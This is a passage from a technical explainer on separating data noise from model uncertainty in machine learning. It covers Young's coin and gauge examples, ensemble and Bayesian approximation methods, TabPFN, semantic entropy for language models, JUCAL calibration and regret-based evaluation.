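They measured detection by *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen incomplete input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen complete one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The results for an ensemble built from one small model, Gemma E2B, were as follows:

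| Uncertainty score | Damaged passages | Ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|
| Specification uncertainty | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Residual noise | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Model uncertainty | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary noise term, without clarifications | 0.74 | 0.50 |

For damaged passages, specification uncertainty improves only slightly on the ordinary noise term. With a somewhat larger version of the model, the scores were even closer, at 0.77 and 0.76. The ambiguous questions provide better evidence for the three-way split, because the ordinary noise term did no better than chance on them. Specification uncertainty had help from GPT-5.6 Luna, but that does not fully explain the difference, since the ordinary noise term still scored only 0.52 when Vashurin and colleagues calculated it from the same clarifications. Plausibly, the ordinary noise term does poorly because a model often picks one meaning of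 an ambiguous question and answers it confidently.

The split was less useful for detecting wrong answers. On intact passages, residual noise scored 0.73 and specification uncertainty 0.56, both below the ordinary noise term's 0.77. Someone who only needs to know when a system should abstain has little reason to calculate the extra term. It is useful when the system can ask a question, if the suggested clarifications are realistic. The system will underestimate specification uncertainty if the clarifications are less varied than what users mean, and overestimate it if they include implausible meanings.

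### When more of the same data does not help

A straight line cannot fit a curve exactly, even with unlimited data. According to the ICLR Blogposts article, researchers disagree about whether this misfit is noise. Some define noise as the error that the best model of the chosen form would still make with infinite data, which includes the misfit. Others define it as the variation of the outcome at a given input, so they treat the misfit as a kind of model uncertainty that a more flexible model could remove but more data could not.

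Heiss and colleagues reply that the disagreement disappears if the model is flexible enough to represent the truth. Young gives an example where this reply does not help, because the models under consideration already include the truth.

In Young's example, an input $X$ is either 0 or 1, and a hidden bit $J$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The label is a fair coin flip when $X = 0$, whatever $J$ is, and equals $J$ when $X = 1$. All the training data come from $X = 0$, and the forecaster must predict the label at $X = 1$.

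Osband and colleagues describe a fair coin, coin 0, and a one-sided coin, coin 1. For example, a forecaster may have watched many flips of coin 0 and have to predict a flip of coin 1.

The two possible predictions for coin 1 are certain and opposite, so the entropy split assigns all $\log 2$ (1 bit) of the entropy to mutual information between $J$ and the outcome, and none to noise.

Flips of coin 0 have the same distribution for both values of $J$, so they provide no information about $J$. The mutual information is still 1 bit after a million flips of coin 0, but a single flip of coin 1 reduces it to zero.

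Young concludes that researchers cannot both measure model uncertainty by mutual information and define it as the part that more training data removes. Under that definition, all of the uncertainty in the example would be noise, because more training data would not remove it. But when measured by mutual information, all of it is model uncertainty and the noise is zero. One observation would also remove all of it.

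The example still works if coin 1 is not perfectly predictable. Suppose it lands heads either 90 percent or 10 percent of the time, with equal probability. The mutual information is then 0.531 bits, however often the forecaster flips coin 0. It falls to an average of 0.211 bits after one flip of coin 1, 0.120 bits after two, and 0.018 bits after five.

Real training data rarely exclude an input completely. Young proves that if even a small share of the examples come from $X = 1$, the uncertainty eventually disappears, as the common definition requires. But this can take far more data than anyone has. If one example in 10,000 comes from the one-sided coin, a dataset of 1,000 examples has about a 90 percent chance of containing none, so the expected mutual information is still 0.90 bits. With 10,000 examples it is 0.37 bits. The forecaster would need roughly 46,000 examples to bring it below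 0.01 bits, although a single flip of the one-sided coin would remove the uncertainty.

Young therefore divides uncertainty into three parts:

- *Aleatoric* uncertainty is the noise that remains when $J$ is known.
- *Sample-reducible* uncertainty is the model uncertainty that more data from the same source would remove.
- *Mechanism-reducible* uncertainty is the model uncertainty that only data from a different source would remove.

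Unlike a single figure for model uncertainty, this division distinguishes the need for more data from the need for different data. More warm-weather flights of the space shuttle would have done little to show which of Draper's six structures gave the right prediction for the seals in a launch at 31°F, but tests of the joint in the cold could have shown this.

How much of the uncertainty falls into each part depends on what the forecaster assumes. In the earlier straight-line example, the data lay between −2 and 2 and the prediction was for an input of 6. If the forecaster assumes that one line holds everywhere, more observations in the same range reduce the uncertainty at 6. If the forecaster allows that the slope might change beyond 2, those observations cannot show whether it does, so part of the uncertainty at 6 is mechanism-reducible.

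Haußmann and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about *domain shift*, where a model is used under conditions different from those in its training data. They count doubt about whether the model still applies as epistemic, although more data from the original conditions does not remove it. Removing it usually takes new data, recalibration or specialist knowledge.

### How an observation can increase model uncertainty

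Model uncertainty can even increase with new data. Young gives a case in which an observation shows only whether two independent bits match, where each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. For example, suppose a valve is equally likely to be open or closed, and its gauge is equally likely to be wired correctly or backwards. The forecaster wants to know whether the valve is open.

Before the forecaster reads the gauge, knowing the wiring would not help predict the valve's position. The mutual information between the two is zero, so the whole bit of uncertainty about the valve is noise. Suppose the gauge then reads "open". The valve is open if the wiring is correct and closed if it is backwards. The forecaster still gives each possibility a 50 percent chance, but learning the wiring would now settle the question, so the reading has changed the 1 bit of uncertainty from noise to model uncertainty.

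Young gives a general formula for the expected fall in model uncertainty from an observation $Z$, where $y$ is the outcome to be predicted:

$$I[J; Z \mid D] - I[J; Z \mid y, D].$$

The positive term is the information that $Z$ gives about $J$, and the subtracted term is the information that $Z$ would give about $J$ to someone who already knew the outcome. In the gauge example, the reading alone gives no information about the wiring, but it gives one bit to someone who can see the valve. The fall is 0 − 1 = −1 bit, so model uncertainty rises by 1 bit.

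The same thing can happen in regression. Young simulated two models that agree about inputs between −3 and 3 but differ in how widely the outcome varies outside that range. All the training inputs were inside that range. At an input of 4, the average mutual information rose from 0.0115 nats with 2 training examples to 0.0145 nats with 32. The extra examples could not show which model was right, but they made each model's prediction at 4 more precise, so the two predictions became easier to tell apart.

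This increase is small and does not mean the forecast got worse. By the forecaster's own beliefs, new data cannot increase the total entropy on average. A rise in model uncertainty can even be a sign of progress. In the gauge example, the total stayed at 1 bit, and the reading made it possible to resolve the uncertainty by checking the wiring.

A rise in mutual information can also be temporary. In another of Young's simulations, the training data could eventually distinguish the two models. Mutual information at the new input rose until there were about 12 examples and then fell. A researcher who stopped at 12 examples might wrongly conclude that more data would not help.

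### What "reducible" has to specify

Defenders of the common definition can reply that "reducible" means reducible in principle by some data, not necessarily by more of the same data. On this reading, Young's example is no problem, because one flip of the one-sided coin removes the uncertainty. Some researchers use the word this way. The ICLR Blogposts article, for instance, describes epistemic uncertainty as something that training data from new regions of the input space could reduce.

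Young answers that anyone who replies this way already accepts the main point, which is that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on which data someone can collect. Young also argues that the stricter reading is "rarely defended and routinely operationalized". For example, some systems collect more examples from the usual source when model uncertainty is high. Researchers often check a measure of model uncertainty by showing that it falls as the training set grows, and one widely used method has this fall built into its formula.

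This criticism applies less to BALD, which selects the input with the largest mutual information. The mutual information is 1 bit for the one-sided coin and zero for the fair coin, so BALD would correctly flip the one-sided coin first if it could choose either one. It would fail only if the one-sided coin were not available. The criticism is stronger for the usual check on measures of model uncertainty, which is whether they fall as the training set grows. In Young's example, a correct measure would stay at 1 bit and fail the check.

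The reply also creates a problem for the other half of the definition. If any data that could in principle be collected counts, that includes measurements of a die's position and speed, and a user's answer when asked which race they meant. Almost everything forecasters call noise, except quantum randomness, would then be reducible. To keep noise separate from model uncertainty, the definition has to allow new examples but hold the inputs fixed, and specify where the new examples may come from.

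A claim that some uncertainty is reducible is useful only if it specifies the inputs, the class of models and the data that someone could gather. According to Vashurin and colleagues, Sale and colleagues (2026) argue that the distinction between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends on the available information, such as whether a user can clarify an ambiguous prompt. Bickford Smith and colleagues' definition of reducible uncertainty also depends on which data arrive.

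For the house sales, the claim that "this uncertainty is reducible" is too vague to test. A forecaster could instead predict that doubling the number of sales used to fit a linear model of selling price on floor area would roughly halve the parameter variance, provided the added sales come from the same city and have a similar spread of floor areas. Adding each house's location to the model could reduce the noise but might increase the parameter variance. The forecaster can compare the costs and effects of collecting more sales and adding location without first deciding which uncertainty is irreducible.

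## How neural networks estimate the two parts, and how well

The formulas for separating data noise from model uncertainty average a neural network's predictions over all settings of its weights, in proportion to each setting's posterior probability. Nobody can compute this average exactly for a large network. The available approximations average over different things, so they give different estimates of noise and model uncertainty.

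### Why the integral is out of reach

Bayes' rule includes a constant that makes the posterior total one, and computing it requires adding up likelihood times prior over every possible setting of the weights. For a straight line with a slope, an intercept and a noise variance, trying ten values of each gives 1,000 settings. A network with one input, two outputs and four hidden layers of 100 units has about 30,700 weights, so trying ten values of each would give $10^{30,700}$ settings. An exact formula can replace this sum for the straight line, but not for a neural network.

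A forecaster who could draw weights from the posterior would not need the constant. With $S$ draws, the average

$$p(y \mid x, D) \approx \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, \theta_s)$$

approximates the predictive integral, and a hundred independent draws are often enough, however many weights there are. The hard part is getting the draws.

### What each method averages over

| Method | How it works | What the prediction averages over |
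|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Simulates a particle that moves through the space of weights and spends more time where the posterior is high | Draws from the posterior, if the simulation runs long enough |
| Variational inference | Adjusts a simple distribution, often an independent bell curve for each weight, to match the posterior | Draws from the simple distribution |
| Laplace approximation | Trains one network and measures how sharply the loss rises around its weights | Draws from a bell curve centred on that network |
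| Monte Carlo dropout | Switches off random units during training, and again when predicting | Random subnetworks of one trained network |
| Deep ensemble | Trains several networks on the same data from different random starts | The networks that training happens to produce |
| Bootstrap ensemble | Trains each network on a random sample of the data | Networks trained on different versions of the dataset |

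Only Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is designed to sample from the posterior itself, and it needs a great deal of computation. *An Isotropic Approach* uses it as a reference for networks with up to about a million weights and switches to variational inference for networks with up to 100 million. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Why machine learning models fail to fully capture epistemic uncertainty*, point out that variational inference and the Laplace approximation often cover only the region around one solution. Ensembles can reach several solutions, but training isn't guaranteed to find them in proportion to their posterior probability.

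With any of these methods, the forecaster can then split the uncertainty using the usual formulas for variance or entropy.

### Different weights that make the same predictions

Many different settings of a network's weights produce the same output. Swapping two hidden units, together with their connections, reorders the weights without changing the output, so a layer of five units has 120 equivalent orderings. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) also studies networks with more units than they need, in which several units can jointly compute what one could compute alone.

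Suppose a unit multiplies its input by a weight of 2, replaces negative results with zero, and multiplies the result by a weight of 3. For a positive input $x$, it contributes $6x$. Two units can produce the same total if one has weights of 1 and 1.5, contributing $1.5x$, and the other has weights of about 1.73 and 2.60, contributing $4.5x$. The squared weights add up to 13 in both versions, so the usual penalty on large weights is the same. The two units could also split the $6x$ in any other proportion.

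No amount of data can distinguish these versions, so the posterior over the weights stays spread out even when the data determine the predictions. Rügamer confirmed this with artificial datasets of 64 to 16,384 examples, generated by a network with five hidden units. As the data grew, the predictions of fitted networks of the same size converged to the truth. The total variance of the weights stayed constant, but their variance within any one ordering of the units vanished.

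Rügamer counts this leftover spread as epistemic uncertainty. It adds nothing to the predictive variance or to the mutual information between the outcome and the weights, so a forecaster can ignore it. In the experiments, sampling methods switched between orderings less than once per run on average. Missing the other orderings does not affect the predictions, because they are the same for every ordering.

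The spread does matter to methods that use the weights directly. For example, some methods for learning several tasks in a row protect the weights that seem important for earlier tasks, and interchangeable weights distort those estimates of importance. Rügamer's exact results cover networks with one hidden layer, but deeper networks have redundant units too.

### Transformers that output the average directly

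Another approach is to train a network to output the Bayesian prediction directly. Developers generate many artificial datasets and train a transformer to predict each outcome from the examples before it. The prediction with the lowest average loss is the Bayesian one, which averages over all the processes that could have generated those examples. TabPFN, a widely used network of this kind for tabular data, learned from datasets generated with causal models and random neural networks, and these datasets act as its prior.

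TabPFN takes a table of examples and returns a predictive distribution in a single pass. This distribution describes only the total uncertainty, because the network never represents a posterior explicitly. Fortini and colleagues separate data noise from model uncertainty by adding the examples one at a time and recording how far the prediction moves. When model uncertainty is low, another example should hardly change the prediction.

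Let $g_k$ be the predicted probability of a "yes" after $k$ examples, and let $\Delta_k = g_k - g_{k-1}$ be its latest change. After $n$ examples, the estimated variance of the underlying probability is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k=1}^{n} k^2 \Delta_k^2.$$

The coin with a uniform prior shows why this works. At flip $k$, the exact forecast changes by $(y_k - g_{k-1})/(k+2)$, where $y_k$ is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and $g_{k-1}$ is the forecast before the flip. Multiplying the squared change by $k^2$ roughly cancels the denominator and leaves the squared forecast error, which averages about $\theta(1-\theta)$ in the long run. The estimate is therefore close to $\theta(1-\theta)/n$, and so is the posterior variance. For 100 flips that alternate between heads and tails, the formula gives 0.0022 and the exact posterior variance is 0.0024. The rest of the total variance of 0.25 is noise.

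Fortini and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of artificial data with ten inputs, repeating each test 50 times. They used the estimated variance to draw bands that should contain the true value 95 percent of the time. With 200 examples, the bands contained it 97, 90 and 87 percent of the time, and with 1,000 examples they contained it at least 98 percent of the time. Bands meant to cover a whole set of test points at once did worse with little data. On one kind of data, their coverage was 48 percent with 200 examples and 96 percent with 1,000.

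The method's estimate can depend on the order of the examples. The theory also requires the changes in the prediction to shrink at a certain rate, and Fortini and colleagues could not check whether this holds for TabPFN. In two of their artificial problems, TabPFN gave all classes nearly equal probabilities far from the data. The predictions there hardly changed as examples came in, so the method classified the uncertainty as noise, even though the dataset had no examples from those regions.

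### Whether the estimates separate the two parts

In 2024, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh published *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, the first large test of whether such estimates measure two different things. They reimplemented 19 methods and tested them on two photograph collections, ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10. Twelve of the methods, including deep ensembles, dropout and the Laplace approximation, give a distribution over predictions that the entropy formula can split.

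Rank correlation measures how similarly the two parts order the images, with 1 meaning the same order and 0 meaning unrelated orders. On ImageNet, the correlation between the noise part and the model part was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.88 for eleven of them. Selecting images with high model uncertainty would therefore have picked largely the same ones as selecting images with high estimated noise.

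Some correlation is expected because ImageNet contains relatively few ambiguous images, so networks learn less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this scarcity accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) object that the true quantities could also be strongly correlated, for instance if a classifier makes most of its avoidable errors on ambiguous images. The estimate of 0.45 does not fully answer this objection because it relies on the networks' own model uncertainty.

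Comparing the estimates with human labels avoids this problem. Several people had labelled each test image, so their disagreement gave a reference for the noise. For almost every method, even the best summary had a rank correlation of only 0.37 to 0.46 with this disagreement.

One method uses the Mahalanobis distance to measure how far an image's internal representation lies from those of the training images. This distance was unrelated to human disagreement but was the best score for detecting corrupted images. Its rank correlation with the entropy of an ordinary classifier was only 0.15, so the distance and the entropy together came much closer to separating the two kinds of uncertainty than the two halves of the entropy split did. But Mucsányi and colleagues had trained the method to recognise corruption of the same severity as in this test, and its advantage disappeared on more severe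 corruption.

### Errors that disagreement cannot detect

The true answers are easier to check in artificial data. Jiménez and colleagues use such data to compare what the methods estimate with the actual sources of error. For squared error, the expected error at an input is the sum of four terms:

- the noise variance
- the *data variance*, which measures how the average prediction changes from one training set to another
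- the *procedural variance*, which comes from randomness in training, such as the initial weights
- the squared *bias*, where the bias is the gap between the true mean and the prediction averaged over training sets and training runs.

Suppose the true mean is 10 and the noise variance is 4. Two networks trained on one dataset predict 9 and 11, and two trained on another dataset predict 13 and 15. Each prediction differs from the average for its dataset by 1, so the procedural variance is 1. The averages for the two datasets are 10 and 14, so the data variance is 4. The overall average is 12, which is 2 above the true mean, so the squared bias is 4. The expected squared error is the sum of the noise variance, squared bias, procedural variance and data variance, which is 4 + 4 + 1 + 4 = 13.

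A deep ensemble trained on either dataset would give a model variance of 1, because its members share training data and differ only in their random starts. This estimate would leave out the other 8 units of avoidable error. A larger ensemble would estimate the procedural variance more precisely but would still leave out the data variance and the bias.

Jiménez and colleagues tested eight methods on a curve that oscillates rapidly for small inputs, where examples are scarce, and is smooth for large inputs, where the noise is greater. As a reference, they trained 200 networks, using ten random starts on each of 20 datasets, and measured how much the predictions varied. The table shows this variance and the corresponding estimates from six of the methods, along with the average size of the bias.

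| Method | Model variance, 100 examples | Model variance, 500 examples | Average bias, 500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (200 networks) | 0.041 | 0.013 | 0.044 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.100 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.085 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.119 |
| Variational inference | 0.079 | 0.009 | 0.097 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.487 | 0.115 |
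| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.378 | 0.129 |

With 100 examples, the deep ensemble's estimate of model uncertainty was about a sixth of the reference, and the Laplace estimate was about 100 times the reference. The reference is an imperfect standard because it describes what would happen with new datasets, while a posterior describes what remains uncertain given one dataset. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo also estimated the noise badly, so its poor result may come from the settings used rather than from the method. Still, differences this large show that estimates of model uncertainty depend heavily on the method.

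None of the methods measures bias, because a network's output contains no information about the true mean. In the rapidly oscillating region, the deep ensemble's members learned similar wrong curves. Their predictions became more similar as the data grew from 50 to 500 examples, but their noise estimate stayed too high because it included the remaining misfit, as a learned variance usually does. Jiménez and colleagues conclude that low model uncertainty is not enough reason to trust a noise estimate, contrary to a common rule of thumb. The test covers only one artificial curve, but any method that estimates model uncertainty from disagreement between networks has this problem when the networks share an error.

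### How training changes an ensemble's disagreement

The disagreement between networks also depends on how long they train and how they start. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young tests ensembles on a problem where the true mutual information is known to be 0.368 nats. The problem matches the earlier example of a forecaster who watches one coin and has to predict another, which lands heads either 90 or 10 percent of the time.

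Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on this problem and repeated the experiment ten times. The average estimate of the mutual information fell from 0.231 nats after ten training steps to 0.00035 nats after 30,000 steps, about a thousandth of the true value.

The estimate collapsed because the networks learned to make the right prediction. They trained on many versions of the problem, and the unknown coin favoured heads in half of them. A network cannot distinguish these versions, so it minimises its average loss by predicting heads with probability 0.5. All eight networks learned to do this, so their predictions no longer differed. To represent the model uncertainty, half of them would have had to predict 0.9 and the other half 0.1.

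This result applies to networks trained across many tasks, such as TabPFN. Retraining TabPFN from several random starts and measuring the disagreement would show how consistently training reaches the Bayesian prediction, not how uncertain that prediction is. The method of Fortini and colleagues avoids this problem because it measures how one network's predictions change when the network is given new examples.

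Most ensembles train all their members on the same dataset. Young analyses this case for linear models with more weights than examples. Suppose a model predicts $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, and the only training example has $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$ and an outcome of 3. Training changes $w_1$ to 3 but leaves $w_2$ at its initial value, because $w_2$ has no effect on the prediction for this example. For a new input with $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, each member therefore predicts 3 plus its own initial value of $w_2$.

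The variance of the ensemble's predictions is therefore the variance of the initial weights. If a forecaster's prior for $w_2$ has a standard deviation of 1, the correct model variance is 1. An ensemble whose initial weights have a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a variance of 0.01, and one with a standard deviation of 3 gives 9. Young proved the general version of this result and checked it with ensembles of 256 models, each with 60 weights and 20 examples. The measured variance typically differed from the formula by about 2 percent.

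The ensemble gives the correct variance if the initial weights have the same spread as the prior. Engineers normally choose the initial scale to make training work well, so a match would be a coincidence. Large networks with noisy data fall between these two cases, and Young's formulas do not apply to them exactly. Heiss and colleagues note that batch size, learning rate, dropout and penalties on large weights also affect an ensemble's diversity, and that practitioners usually choose these settings without considering diversity.

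### Sampling answers from a language model

A user can ask a language model the same question many times and count how often each answer appears. Most chatbots choose words partly at random, so the answers may differ. If half of the answers are "Phobos" and half are "Deimos", their entropy is 1 bit. *Semantic entropy* is the entropy when answers with the same meaning, such as "Phobos" and "It is Phobos", are counted as one.

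Repeated sampling shows how a model spreads its probability over answers, but not why. Every answer comes from the same weights, so the samples contain no disagreement between models. Suppose a model answers "Phobos" half the time and "Deimos" half the time, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. If the question is "Name a moon of Mars", the entropy reflects two correct answers. If the question is "Which moon of Mars is larger?", only one answer is correct, and the same entropy reflects the model's uncertainty about which one. More samples would measure the entropy more precisely but would not distinguish the two cases.

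Low entropy can also mislead, because a model that has learned a false claim may repeat it in every sample, which gives an entropy of zero. Comparing several independently trained models could reveal some of these errors, but training a large language model several times takes an enormous amount of computation. Models trained on similar text may also share the error.

Researchers often test uncertainty estimates on questions with a single right answer, where high entropy is a good sign that the model doesn't know the answer. For a language model, noise in the outcomes includes questions with several valid answers. A well-informed model may spread its probability over those answers, so high entropy no longer indicates ignorance. According to *An Isotropic Approach*, Tomov and colleagues found in 2025 that existing estimators did little better than chance once the outcomes contained substantial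 noise.

*An Isotropic Approach* estimates model uncertainty in a single language model without sampling. It calculates how strongly the probability of an answer depends on each weight, then assumes all weights are equally and independently uncertain. If a probability depends on two weights with slopes of 0.3 and 0.4, and each weight has a standard deviation of 0.1, the variance of the probability is about $(0.3^2 + 0.4^2) \times 0.1^2 = 0.0025$. The real standard deviation of the weights is unknown, so the method can rank one model's answers by model uncertainty but cannot show how large that uncertainty is compared with the noise. The noise estimate is the average of $p(1-p)$ over the words of the answer, where $p$ is the probability of each word.

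The paper tests whether these scores predict wrong answers from four language models. The question sets include TriviaQA, which asks for facts, and TruthfulQA, which targets popular misconceptions. The table gives the average AUROC for ranking wrong answers above right ones, where 0.5 is chance.

| Score | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rating of its answer | 0.69 | 0.55 |
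| Semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Noise estimate | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Model-uncertainty estimate | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Noise and model uncertainty combined | 0.61 | 0.63 |

On TriviaQA, the model-uncertainty estimate was barely better than chance. High model uncertainty may therefore not be a general sign of factual errors, since a model can be as confident in a false answer as in a true one. On TruthfulQA, where questions have a popular but incorrect answer, combining the two estimates worked best, but the combination's AUROC of 0.63 is too low to rely on for individual answers. A classifier trained on the scores of three models did no better than chance on the remaining model.

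These experiments measure how well the scores detect errors, not whether one score measures noise and the other measures model uncertainty. Vashurin and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this by using suggested clarifications to separate ambiguous questions from other sources of uncertainty.

### Where ensembles help

An ensemble can improve predictions even if it does not represent a posterior and its members' disagreement is a poor measure of model uncertainty. In the example where networks predict 9 and 11 when trained on one dataset and 13 and 15 when trained on another, averaging the two predictions for each dataset removes the procedural variance and reduces the expected squared error from 13 to 12.

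Uncertainty estimates can also detect errors without separating their causes. Mucsányi and colleagues corrupted ImageNet photographs until accuracy fell below 25 percent, and almost every method still ranked wrong predictions as more uncertain than right ones about as well as before. On CIFAR-10, however, error detection worsened as accuracy fell. Most methods had an AUROC within 0.014 of an ordinary network's, so someone who only wants to detect errors on familiar kinds of images may gain little from an ensemble.

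Ensembles have a clearer advantage with unfamiliar inputs. A "shallow" ensemble, whose members share most of their layers, detected corrupted images better than any other method that gives a distribution over predictions. But it did so using a summary of its predictions other than the two parts of the entropy split. When Mucsányi and colleagues used those two parts, the ensemble did no better than an ordinary network.

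Disagreement can also help to choose data or actions, as in Osband and colleagues' tests of joint predictions. They added random functions to ensembles, which act like a prior. Young's linear example suggests that an ordinary ensemble lacks such a prior. For choosing data or actions, the ranking of the options may be useful even if the estimated amounts of uncertainty are wrong.

### Recalibrating both parts

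Calibration adjusts a model's probabilities to match outcomes in held-out data. The usual method for a classifier, *temperature scaling*, divides its scores by a constant, which makes its predictions either all more confident or all less confident. It therefore cannot correct both errors in an ensemble that is underconfident on familiar inputs and overconfident on unfamiliar ones.

Heiss and colleagues propose JUCAL, a method that adjusts an ensemble's predictions with two constants. The first, $c_1$, divides every member's scores, which mainly changes the noise estimate. The second, $c_2$, multiplies each member's distance from the ensemble's average score, which changes how much the members disagree. JUCAL uses the pair that maximizes the likelihood of the held-out labels.

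For two classes, the score can be the logarithm of the odds. Suppose an ensemble has two members, which both give a familiar image a score of 2 but give an unfamiliar image scores of 3 and 1. The average probability is 0.88 for the familiar image and 0.84 for the unfamiliar one, so the ensemble is almost as confident about the unfamiliar image. Setting $c_2$ to 3 leaves the familiar image's scores at 2 but changes the unfamiliar image's scores to 5 and −1. The average probability stays at 0.88 for the familiar image and falls to 0.63 for the unfamiliar one.

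Heiss and colleagues tested JUCAL on the same six text-classification datasets as before, both at full size and cut to a tenth. They used ensembles of 5 or 50 language models with 17 million to 770 million weights. Compared with the best existing calibration methods, JUCAL reduced the average negative log-likelihood by up to 15 percent. A prediction can also be a set of labels, made large enough to include the right one at a chosen rate, usually 99 percent. JUCAL made these sets up to 20 percent smaller. On most datasets, an ensemble of 5 models calibrated with JUCAL did better than a temperature-scaled ensemble of 50, so JUCAL can cut the computation for each prediction by about nine-tenths.

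These results show that the averaged predictions improved, but they are weaker evidence about how well the two parts are estimated. Two members that both predict 0.5 get the same score on any label as two that predict 0.9 and 0.1, because both pairs average 0.5, even though the split between data noise and model uncertainty is very different. JUCAL can estimate $c_2$ only because it uses the same value for all inputs. If the ensemble's disagreement is too large on some inputs and too small on others, a single constant cannot correct both. It also cannot correct an error that all the members share.

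### Measuring avoidable error

Paplhám and colleagues propose testing estimates of model uncertainty against *regret*, the difference between a model's expected loss and that of the best possible prediction. In the earlier example of an image for which 70 percent of labels are "cat", predicting "cat" with probability 0.9 gives an expected loss of 0.76 nats, while the best prediction, 0.7, gives 0.61. The regret is 0.15 nats, and the remaining 0.61 comes from noise. For an exact Bayesian model, mutual information equals the expected regret under logarithmic loss, so regret is what mutual information is supposed to estimate.

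In this test, the model rejects the inputs with the highest estimated model uncertainty, and the researchers average the regret on the rest. They repeat this for every possible share of rejected inputs and combine the results into a score, which is 0 for the best possible ordering of the inputs and 1 for a random one. Bias counts towards regret, so a method scores worse if its networks confidently make the same error, which a test based only on agreement between networks would miss.

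Paplhám and colleagues compared 14 methods on datasets with repeated human labels. Some methods that ranked near the top on one test ranked near the bottom on another. The researchers explain this by showing that each test has a different ideal score:

| Test | What the ideal score measures |
|---|---|
| Detecting unfamiliar inputs | How much more common the input is in the unfamiliar data than in the familiar data |
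| Choosing examples to label | How much the new label would reduce errors across all inputs |
| Avoiding wrong predictions | The total expected loss at the input |
| Avoiding regret | The avoidable part of the loss at the input |

An image from a new camera may be unfamiliar but easy to classify, so it should score high on a test for unfamiliar inputs and low on regret, the avoidable error. Success at detecting unfamiliar inputs is therefore weak evidence that a method measures regret. Paplhám and colleagues prove that the ideal score for limiting both total loss and regret is a weighted sum of the true noise and the true regret, with at least as much weight on regret as on noise.

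The test needs enough labels per input. If 70 percent of people would call an image a cat, the share who do so among ten random labellers has a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, so even a perfect prediction of 0.7 would appear to have some regret. Human labels may also differ from the truth, so a model can score well by predicting common human mistakes.

Young proposes a test for a narrower question, whether more data from the same source could reduce the model uncertainty at a given input. If such data contain no information about which model is right, the expected mutual information cannot fall as they accumulate, so a clear fall shows that they do contain some. Young compared datasets of 2 and 24 examples, using 8,000 simulated datasets of each size. The test detected a fall in all ten runs where the data could identify the right model and in none of the ten where they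 could not. But Young could calculate the mutual information exactly because the simulations used known models. For an ordinary neural network, the test would need a reliable estimate of it, which ensembles do not yet provide.
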